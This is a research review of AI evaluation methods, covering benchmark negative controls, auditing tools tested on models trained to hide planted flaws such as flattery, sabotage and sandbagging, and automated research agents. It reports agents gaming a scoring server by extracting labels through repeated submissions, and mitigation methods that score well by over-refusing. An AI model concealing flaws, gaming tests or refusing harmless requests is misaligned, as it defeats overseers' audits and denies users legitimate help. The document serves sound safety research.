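Some of the new tasks overlapped with construction tasks by chance, including 58 in one group. Without the overlapping tasks, the two differences were 5.1 and 7.1 points, so the overlap does not explain the result. Runs with no output explain some of the difference between the GPT models. GPT-5.4 produced no output in 10% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 7%, and the software counted those runs as failures. On tasks for which both models produced a patch, GPT-5.5 led by 3.9 points, compared with 5.3 points overall. The overall figure is the right one if the user cares about runs with no output.

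GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 points lower than GPT-5.4 in one of the five groups. That group had only 42 tasks, and the two models' results differed on four of them, three in favour of GPT-5.4. The loss could therefore be due to chance, which is why a team should not rely on one group's benchmark to choose between two similar models. Raising Opus 4.7's effort from high to extra high brought no further gain, even though the model took 20% more turns.

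On two further benchmarks that Benchmark Factory built for another organisation, a Claude Opus 4.8 grader ranked the agents exactly as GPT-5.5 did but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. A pass mark set for one grader would therefore be wrong for the other. The matching rankings also make it less likely, though still possible, that GPT-5.5 won its comparison because it was grading its own work.

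### Deliberately broken benchmarks

A negative control is a test on something known to be faulty. If a broken benchmark passes the acceptance checks, passing them means little. For one control, Shahidi and colleagues built a benchmark from trivial code changes, each affecting one file and at most five lines. For the others, they rescored new runs of four models on the second group's benchmark, using five kinds of broken grading. The table gives pass rates in per cent for the top tier, the two middle models and the bottom tier.

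| Fault | Pass rates | Pairs in the right order, by average score | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the real grader) | 73 / 65, 71 / 64 | 5 of 5 | Margin too small on two pairs |
| Trivial code changes | 95 / 91, 93 / 91 | 4 of 5 | Range and order |
| Original patches shuffled among tasks | 0 / 0, 0 / 0 | 0 of 5 | Range and order |
| Grader reads only the agent's account of its work | 96 / 94, 96 / 90 | 5 of 5 | Range |
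| Grader never sees the original patch | 100 / 98, 100 / 90 | 5 of 5 | Range |
| Score depends only on length | 65 / 54, 58 / 54 | 3 of 5 | Order |
| Pass mark of 10 out of 100 | 100 / 98, 98 / 98 | 5 of 5 | Range |

The normal checks rejected all the broken versions, but they also rejected the real grader, because two of its pairs differed by only one task out of 52. Shahidi and colleagues had anticipated this and set a looser rule before rescoring. It rejects a grader if its pass rates fall outside the allowed range, or if it misses the margin and also orders at most three of the five pairs correctly by average score. This rule accepts the real grader and rejects the broken ones.

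Three broken versions of the grader ordered every pair correctly and failed only because their pass rates exceeded the limit. An equally faulty but stricter grader might have stayed under the limit and been accepted.

When the agent finished building the benchmark, the bottom-tier model passed 35% of tasks in both the construction set and the holdout. In the rerun of the real grader, that tier passed 64%, and the gap between top and bottom shrank from 32 points to 9, even though a newer model, Opus 4.8, had taken the top place. The gap at acceptance was thus a poor guide to the later gap. The rerun used different tasks and newer software to run the models, and either could explain the change.

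Direct tests of the grader were more encouraging. On 142 tasks, it accepted the original patch every time and never accepted a patch that only added comments, a patch from another task, or padding of the right length. It accepted 8% to 28% of patches that covered only half of the original's files. In a separate demonstration on 40 tasks, Shahidi and colleagues told an agent to make no edits and then claim success. Its pass rate dropped from 76% to zero, and the grader identified the false claim each time.

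The size of the margin also affects how often a benchmark passes by luck. When the researchers shuffled the models' results, a 3-point margin raised the share of five-attempt series that passed from at most 1.4% to between 3.3% and 4.9%. A larger margin also has a drawback, since even 5 points was enough to reject the real grader on a small sample.

### What experts found in the tasks

Three engineers from the company reviewed 30 randomly chosen tasks, with one engineer reviewing each task. They rated 15 tasks as good, nine as acceptable and six as poor. Of 58 grader verdicts, they considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong.

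In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed an agent for not guessing details of the original patch that the task description had left out, such as the priority of certain items. Automatic checks that compare models miss this fault when it lowers all their pass rates alike. The ranking can still be correct, but a team that wants to know what share of its work an agent can do will get an estimate that is too low.

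The reviewers could see the models' names and the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with the grader. Each task had only one reviewer, so we can't measure how often reviewers would disagree. The experts reviewed only accepted benchmarks, and all of them came from one company. There was no hand-made benchmark for the same code to compare against.

### What recovering a release order proves

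GPT-5.5 came out after GPT-5.4, so ranking the two by release date gives the same order as Benchmark Factory without running either model. The significance test shows that the 5.3-point difference is probably not a result of which tasks the software drew. But GPT-5.5 may not write better code for these developers, because a grader that rewarded some other trait of newer models could produce the same difference.

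The comparison of effort levels is more informative in one way, because both results come from the same model, so release date can't explain the difference. But the answer was again easy to predict, and the grader could have been responding to a side effect of effort. On the two further benchmarks, higher effort raised the overall score, but more of the patches were larger than the original, and marks for staying within the task fell. Sometimes the extra changes were useful work that the original patch lacked.

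The most useful test would be a pair in which the older model is better, but Benchmark Factory's acceptance rule makes such pairs hard to find. In the fifth group, the first candidate benchmark ranked a bottom-tier model above a middle-tier one in two rounds and again on the holdout, with a combined p-value of 0.049. The researchers rejected the candidate. There were practical reasons to start again, since it covered only five projects because the software couldn't yet check out the others. But the ranking may have been right for those five, and nobody tested the pair again because the next version used different models.

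In the first group, similar evidence led to the opposite decision. Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6, which the researchers had expected to be stronger. Three graders and a check that ran the code confirmed this, so the researchers put the two models in the same tier and kept the tasks. The fifth group had no such outside check. Without one, a rule that requires stronger models to win will remove faulty benchmarks along with any that correctly show an exception to the expected ranking.

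## Auditing tools tested on models with planted flaws

Benchmark Factory's researchers could at least say which model they expected to win, but alignment auditors start with less information. They search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, such as flattery, sabotage or a secret loyalty. If they find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed a flaw, and for an ordinary model nobody knows which.

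To test an auditing tool against a known answer, researchers train a model to have a flaw of their choosing and check whether the tool finds it. Such a model is often called a model organism. Once someone adjusts the tool to find more of the planted flaws, the model becomes a calibration model.

The tool may then learn to recognise signs of the planting instead of the flaw. Researchers plant most flaws by fine-tuning (further training) a finished model on a narrow set of texts about one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this leaves a mark in the model's activations. Averaging the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned model and the original, then adding an amplified version of that average while the model writes, often produces text that reveals the planted behaviour. A flaw that emerged slowly from ordinary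 training might leave no such mark.

### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it.

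The first planting method trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. An automated red team then coaxed the models into confessing, and a language model rewrote the confessions to remove the admission. The researchers trained half the models to conceal the behaviour by fine-tuning them on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to do. Before the concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1% respectively.

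The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most of the 13 tool configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and a run succeeds if a judge model finds that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration.

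This scoring is lenient. An auditor that had learned the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed in 71% of runs (10/14) without examining any model. The best real configuration succeeded in 58.0%. Nothing suggests that the agent knew the list, but a team that tuned an auditor on all 14 behaviours could teach it the list by accident. Wrong guesses are not penalised, and all 56 models have a planted flaw, so the success rate does not measure false alarms.

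Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with fine-tuned concealment, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. The planting method also determined which tools helped. The table shows the average effect of five white-box tools, which read or alter the model's activations, compared with chat alone.

| Planting | Concealment | Change in success rate, percentage points |
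|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fine-tuning | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Fine-tuning | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

White-box tools would have looked helpful on a benchmark made only of models like those in the first row, but they hurt auditing performance on the models in the last two rows.

The best tool has the same weakness. It makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, with a second model writing varied openings. On models trained on documents, the agent using this tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs when fine-tuning was used to teach concealment and 82.6% when KTO was used. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool probably works by getting the model to reproduce documents like those that planted the flaw. Another tool has the model write the user's next message.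 Models trained to flatter Anthropic staff wrote messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. A flaw that didn't come from a concentrated set of training texts would be harder to find with either tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 covered six of the 14 behaviours, each planted in both ways, and all had fine-tuned concealment. The first two rows of the table therefore each include six tuning models out of 14, while the KTO rows include none. On average, white-box tools helped only in the rows with tuning models. This doesn't prove overfitting, because KTO models may be harder to audit, but separate averages for the six tuning behaviours and the other eight would help show whether the tools overfit. One of the two showcase results comes from a tuning model with a planted opposition to AI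 regulation. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features raised detection of that behaviour from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The other showcase behaviour, flattery towards Anthropic staff, was not used for tuning, and the user-message tool exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Full agent runs were too expensive during tuning, so the researchers judged a tool by whether its output contained useful evidence. This was an imperfect proxy for whether the tool helped the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Another tool, which steers the model towards honesty, often made the model admit to flaws it did not have. The agent's success rate was 22.3% with that tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone.

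### The same flaw, planted seven ways

Some AuditBench models may be easier to audit because they show their flaw more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in two small base models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

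Detection still varied widely. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, was among the least successful tools when the researchers had put the quirk into the data for OLMo's own preference training instead of adding it to the finished model. That training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Planting a quirk in this data is closer to how a flaw might arise in practice.

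The researchers trained another 96 models on answers written by models that already had a quirk or were instructed to show one. The oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models, but in only 16.3% for models that had learned it from a trained model's answers. When the model that wrote the answers had learned its quirk through DPO, the figure was 5.6%.

No planting method was consistently the easiest to detect. The ranking changed from quirk to quirk, and sometimes between the two base models. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training for the baking quirk with the data in two other orders and got similar scores, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, the quirks were trivial, and the main tests let the tools compare each model with the original from before the quirk was planted,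 which an auditor of a frontier model often doesn't have.

### A bias that the model states

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) helps explain why some planted flaws are easier to find than others. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to each show one of three biases on medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They varied the training method and settings, and kept 163 models that showed their bias often enough.

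An auditing agent received ten of a model's biased answers and could then question the model for up to 15 turns. A judge model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of each model's biased answers in which its written reasoning explicitly relied on the bias. This share correlated with the success of audits that used only the model's text, at 0.79.

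An auditor's success could depend heavily on how often the model states its bias. Suppose an auditor reads ten biased answers and finds the bias only if at least one of them states it. If the model states it 20% of the time, the auditor succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the model states it 2% of the time, the probability is 18%, although the auditor and the bias are the same.

An auditor's success rate on models whose flaws were planted by one method therefore partly measures how openly those models state their flaws. Wang and colleagues trained their models only on the choice of answer, so the written reasoning came from the base model and nothing taught it to hide the bias. AuditBench, by contrast, trains models to conceal their flaws. An auditor could do well on one set and badly on the other, and neither score would predict its success on a natural flaw unless one knew how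 readily the model would mention that flaw.

The 0.79 correlation does not prove that stating a bias causes the agent to detect it. The agent found the racial bias most easily, then the gender bias, then the age bias, so part of the correlation may reflect differences among just three biases, which provide far less evidence than 163 unrelated models would.

Planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that change the audit's results. Wang and colleagues describe two of Szablewski and colleagues' baking models that showed the quirk equally often, though one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models from that study, a tool that translates activations into words recovered the quirk better from models with higher general knowledge scores (correlation 0.76). In the medical models, the correlation was positive for one bias and negative for the other, so no single correction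 for damage would suit both. A similar tool revealed more about the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy (0.49), but less about the gender bias in models that were better at conversation (−0.40).

Researchers also disagree on how to make planted flaws more natural. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing unrelated data into the training. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the medical models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. They prefer to scale down the planted change after training. One model with the age bias showed it about as often at 80% strength as at full strength, and weaker settings brought its other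 behaviour closer to the original's.

### Auditors trained on planted flaws

Some tools are trained directly on models with planted flaws. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on hundreds of models that have known behaviours and were made from one base model. Adding the adapter to one of these models makes the model describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter is meant to do the same for new models made from that base.

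The researchers trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on different numbers of behaviour categories. When tested on new behaviours from the training categories, models described their behaviour correctly 20.5% of the time after training on one category and 64.4% after training on seven. On AuditBench models, which come from a different training process, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. AuditBench models have also been trained not to confess, so the gap between 64.4% and 10.0% reflects both overfitting and a harder task. Even so, testing only on new behaviours from the training categories would have greatly overestimated how well the adapters work on AuditBench models.

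The adapter also makes models report flaws that aren't there. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the base model, which had no planted flaws, many of the behaviours the model reported came from the adapter's training set. For Llama 3.3 70B, including a category of harmless roles among the training models cut the rate at which AuditBench models described one group of harmful traits from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter towards describing harmless behaviour.

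Larger models gave better results. With an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, versus 53% for the next-best tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The adapter also gave a signal on two models from an earlier study that had learned to underperform deliberately. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. Some form of deliberate underperformance appeared in 33.0% of the adapter's answers about them, versus 15.8% for comparable AuditBench models without that flaw, but the answers did not name the specific behaviour.

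Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, observed this kind of overfitting during training. Their ordinary adapter had almost memorised its training models within 300 steps. Its success rate on AuditBench peaked early and then fell slightly, while the training error stayed close to zero. They then made extra training models by averaging the weights of pairs of models with planted behaviours, so that each blend had some of both behaviours. When three-quarters of the training examples were these blends, the success rate on AuditBench was 4.7 percentage points higher, averaged over six training runs. The blends take almost no compute to make, but they contain only behaviours that someone had already planted.

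### What Bloom's checks cover

Auditors look for unknown flaws, but a developer may also want to know how often a model shows a particular one. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically builds evaluations to measure this. A researcher describes a behaviour, and language models then write scenarios that might provoke it, play the user and any tools, and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

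Gupta and colleagues first checked the judge by labelling 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and comparing 11 judge models with their labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 conversations, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation is 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had finished the judge's instructions before labelling these conversations, but had refined the instructions by studying those two models' mistakes, which they say probably favoured both.

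Next, the researchers gave Claude models ten quirks through a system prompt, a standing instruction that they hid from the judge. Bloom scored the instructed model clearly higher than the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much, so it was not a clean control. The test was also fairly easy, because Bloom was given the behaviour to look for and the models had not been trained to conceal it. Even so, the result depended on which model played the user. For a quirk in which the model grows ever more enthusiastic, the gap between instructed and ordinary models was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six when other models did.

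Gupta and colleagues then compared 16 frontier models on four behaviours: going along with a user's delusions, sabotage under instruction, self-preservation, and favouring themselves in decisions. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and the scores mostly varied little between sets. This shows that Bloom's results are repeatable, but its ranking of the models could still be wrong. Nobody knows how often the models really show these behaviours, and a judge that consistently misread one developer's style would also produce repeatable scores.

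The researchers have an outside comparison for one of the four behaviours, self-favouring. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation. A random ranking would match one time in 24, and the researchers had given Bloom example conversations modelled on that evaluation. The match is good evidence that Bloom can reproduce a known test, but it is little evidence about the other 12 models or the other three behaviours.

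### From planted flaws to production models

Anthropic researchers built three auditing agents in 2025 and tested them on models with planted flaws. The first investigates a model freely. The researchers tested it on the model from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which secretly aimed to exploit errors in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Three of the four human teams in that study had found the objective. A single agent found it in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. The second agent builds tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through many suspicious transcripts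 to identify them.

The developers used the hidden-objective game to both improve and test the first agent, and they acknowledge that the result may be unrepresentative. The game has only one planted-flaw model, so some of the rise from 13% to 42% could be specific to that model.

In production models, the agents also found behaviours that no one had planted. The third agent found several that are described in the Claude 4 system card, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the researchers called a "spiritual bliss" state. These finds do not give a detection rate, because nobody has a list of the flaws the agent missed.

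Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the auditing methods that Anthropic uses on its production models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Including harmless models made it possible to check for false alarms, which AuditBench does not do, but two is a very small sample. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result does not extend to models that conceal their aims.

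### Which splits these studies used

The splits for an auditor follow the same logic as those for a benchmark, but they concern how the flaw got into the model.

| What is new | Who tested it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Shenoy and colleagues; in part, Sheshadri and colleagues | Whether the tool recognises the planting method |
| Planting method | Shenoy and colleagues; Boëlle and colleagues; in part, Sheshadri and colleagues | Whether it finds flaws that nobody planted |
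| Base model | Szablewski and colleagues | Whether small models predict results on large ones |
| Naturally arising flaw | The 2025 agents and Gupta and colleagues, without known answers | How many flaws the tool misses |

Sheshadri and colleagues' tests are only partly held out. They kept eight behaviours out of tuning, but their main averages combine these with the six they tuned on. They tuned on both methods of planting behaviours, so the only training method new to the tools was KTO, which they used to teach concealment. They also released versions of their models based on Qwen3-14B, but their main results come from one base model. An introspection adapter can't be tested on another base model, because its weights fit only the one it was trained on. A developer would have to train a new adapter, so success on a second base model would show that the training method transfers, not the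 adapter itself.

A held-out model can also be less new than it looks. In one of Boëlle and colleagues' tests, the 90 test models were newly fine-tuned on unseen data, but the training set contained other models fine-tuned for the same 90 tasks. The adapter therefore had to recognise a familiar task in new weights rather than describe a new task.

For naturally arising flaws, the closest thing to a known answer is a flaw that people later confirm by other means. In one small example, Gupta and colleagues found self-promotion in an ordinary Claude model and confirmed it by reading the conversations. Testing auditing tools on a collection of such cases, kept from everyone who tunes the tools, would give a detection rate for natural flaws, but only for the kinds that someone had already found.

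## Training methods found by automated researchers and tested on other models

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes an idea, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose its next idea. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, such agents searched for training methods, which are procedures for changing how a model behaves. They looked for methods that scored well on a fixed evaluation, whereas EvalBuilder produced the evaluation itself. As with EvalBuilder, the question is whether the result transfers, because the agents develop a method on a few small models and datasets, and its users want it to work on others.

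To test a training method on a new model, researchers have to repeat the training instead of reusing the original model's trained weights. They often use new data that the new model writes itself. A method can therefore fail because it relied on something that only the original model did well.

### Performance gap recovered

The first study concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The set-up stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, it compares three models:

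PGR = (P_student − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

P_weak is the performance of the weak teacher, P_student that of the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and P_ceiling that of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, then the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Each point of student accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 here, and by more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is narrower, so a narrow gap makes the measure noisy.

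PGR depends on the task as well as the method. In the 2023 paper, simply training on the weak labels often recovered more than half the gap on standard language benchmarks when the student was large. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which answers people prefer, it recovered only about 10%. It is therefore best to compare a method's PGR with that of other methods on the same dataset.

### Nine agents and one test set

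*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a search by nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents worked on a dataset of chat preferences, in which a model picks the better of two answers. They shared findings and code, and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Part of the test data came from the same sources as the training data, and the rest came from two other collections, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

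Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours.

The agents could submit as often as they liked and use their test scores to guide the search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set in effect a validation set. Some agents trained a model with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted correct answers from the server by changing their prediction on one example at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. Because each example had only two possible answers, this revealed the label. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

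Luck in selection probably explains only a small part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. If the gap between teacher and ceiling were 20 points, that rise would be about 15 points of accuracy, while the standard error with only 500 test examples is about 2 points. But the 0.97 is a calibration result, so it can't show whether the method works elsewhere.

### Transfer to mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two other datasets, one on checking mathematical answers and one on checking computer programs. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings, but not to add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives the results.

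| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | – | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on judgements the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

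This is good evidence that the best method did more than fit the chat test set, since a method that only fit that set would have gained nothing on mathematics. The test shows transfer to new tasks, but it covers only two methods and, apart from the production trial described below, one pair of models. A different teacher and student might give quite different results.

The mathematics and code datasets also had weaknesses. In earlier runs on the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the code data, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. Wen and colleagues had built separate test splits with harder or different questions, but methods that exploited patterns in the data passed those too, because the splits contained the same patterns. They therefore used these datasets only to check methods from the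 chat search, and they recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training software and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the study describes a different one. That method, which corrects the teacher's labels, had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below 0.97.

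1. The untrained strong model compares the two answers under several prompts and in both orders, which gives a rough probability that each is better.
2. The software estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example.
3. It combines the two using Bayes' rule to get a corrected label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its predictions then help to correct the labels again, and the cycle runs twice.

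Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on such examples. If the strong model gives B a probability of 90%, the corrected probability of A is (0.7 × 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 21%, so the label changes to B. If the strong model gives B only 55%, the corrected probability of A is about 66%, so the label stays A.

In the production trial, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. The second method failed on code for a similar reason, because it also needed good judgements from an untrained model. So the trial is evidence that such methods depend on how well the student model judges before training. One method with no clear gain is little evidence about automated research in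 general, and the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a production model.

### Ten alignment failures

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and invented facts. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

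Each search used three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the software computed the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the target model's score before training with the agents' method. The formula resembles PGR, except that the ceiling is a perfect score instead of the score of a model trained on correct labels. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which favours methods that work on every benchmark in the set. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks has an arithmetic mean of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%, while a method that closes 40% on all three scores 40% by either measure.

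The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw a test example. Another benchmark for each failure was hidden in files that the agents had no permission to read. A monitoring model checked each method's code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks that guided the search, according to Anthropic's summary. For deception, the agents averaged 85% over several runs, while six human researchers' proposals averaged 20%. These are calibration scores. The comparison also favours the agents, because they had about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the comparison as direct.

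The held-out benchmarks are better evidence. For all ten failures, the model trained with the method that scored highest in the search beat the model with no extra training for that failure. If each method had been equally likely to help or harm, the chance of this result would be 1 in 1,024. That baseline is easy to beat, however, and beating it doesn't show that the agents' methods transfer better than ones a person would have written.

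The hidden benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble the ones used in the search. For invented facts, the agents tuned on tests of answers and claims based on documents, and the hidden benchmark tested summaries from another dataset. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing, the hidden benchmark tested an agent using tools. But the hidden benchmark for power-seeking consisted of unseen games from a benchmark already used in the search, and the one for privacy was likewise another part of a benchmark already used. Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the others, so a method that stops a model from lying under pressure could pass and still do nothing about a model that lies because someone told it to.

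Alongside these gains, scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Drops in all ten are unlikely to be noise, but no single drop was large enough to fail the acceptance check. A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

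### Tuning on one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by giving some teams only one. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its single benchmark. Its winning method did much worse on two other benchmarks from the main search, widening the gap by 11.9% on one and closing only 2.0% of it on the other.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three larger teams working on jailbreaks. Each team had eight agents and the same target model, but a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that had not been used to develop it. For all three methods, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on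 a scale from 0 to 1.

These methods had specialised to one benchmark, although no agent had seen its questions. An agent that tries dozens of methods and sees a score for each can find one that suits the benchmark's format or grader. The experiment contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim, elsewhere in the paper, that an agent can't overfit a benchmark if it never sees the test examples.

A model can score higher on a refusal benchmark by refusing more requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model complied with 6% of harmless requests, while the check required at least 58%.

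The experiment also makes the main result more convincing, because it shows that methods can fail on unseen benchmarks for the same behaviour. But it covered only four winning methods and two kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues did not vary the number of benchmarks step by step, so it is unclear whether two would be enough or whether five are too few for some failures. They recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which ones lead to methods that generalise.

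### The top half of the leaderboard

The researchers next tested the methods with Petri. One model invents scenarios and talks to the target over several turns, and a judge model scores the target's worst behaviour from 1 (best) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles. The scenarios were not influenced by any of the methods, and Petri scores were not used to choose the methods.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods and tested the one with the best hidden-benchmark score on Petri. For the seven failures that humans also worked on, they chose from the top three. With about 200 test examples, picking the best of three equally good methods would inflate its score by at most about 3 points on average, so this selection should do little harm. Chen and colleagues rightly call the hidden benchmark a validation set and Petri the test.

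The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Petri is a useful test because it shares no format or scenarios with the benchmarks. But each audit tests for the same mechanism as the search, and its judge comes from the same developer as the agents that designed the methods. Petri's scores also depend on how well it detects the behaviour.

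For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using 100 three-turn conversations each. This leaderboard includes only methods that passed the ability checks and had a positive score.

| Method's position | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
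| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the middle method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the middle method scored slightly better than the winner, and the bottom method did worse than no training, even though its benchmark score was positive.

The results suggest that the agents could have stopped halfway up the leaderboard and lost almost nothing, but they don't establish it. For deception, the 95% intervals are 5.42 ± 0.64 for the middle method and 5.65 ± 0.61 for the winner, so the difference is 0.23 ± 0.88. The winner could therefore be about 0.65 points better than the middle method, which is nearly a third of the middle method's gain. With four methods for each of two failures, a slow improvement would be hard to distinguish from a plateau.

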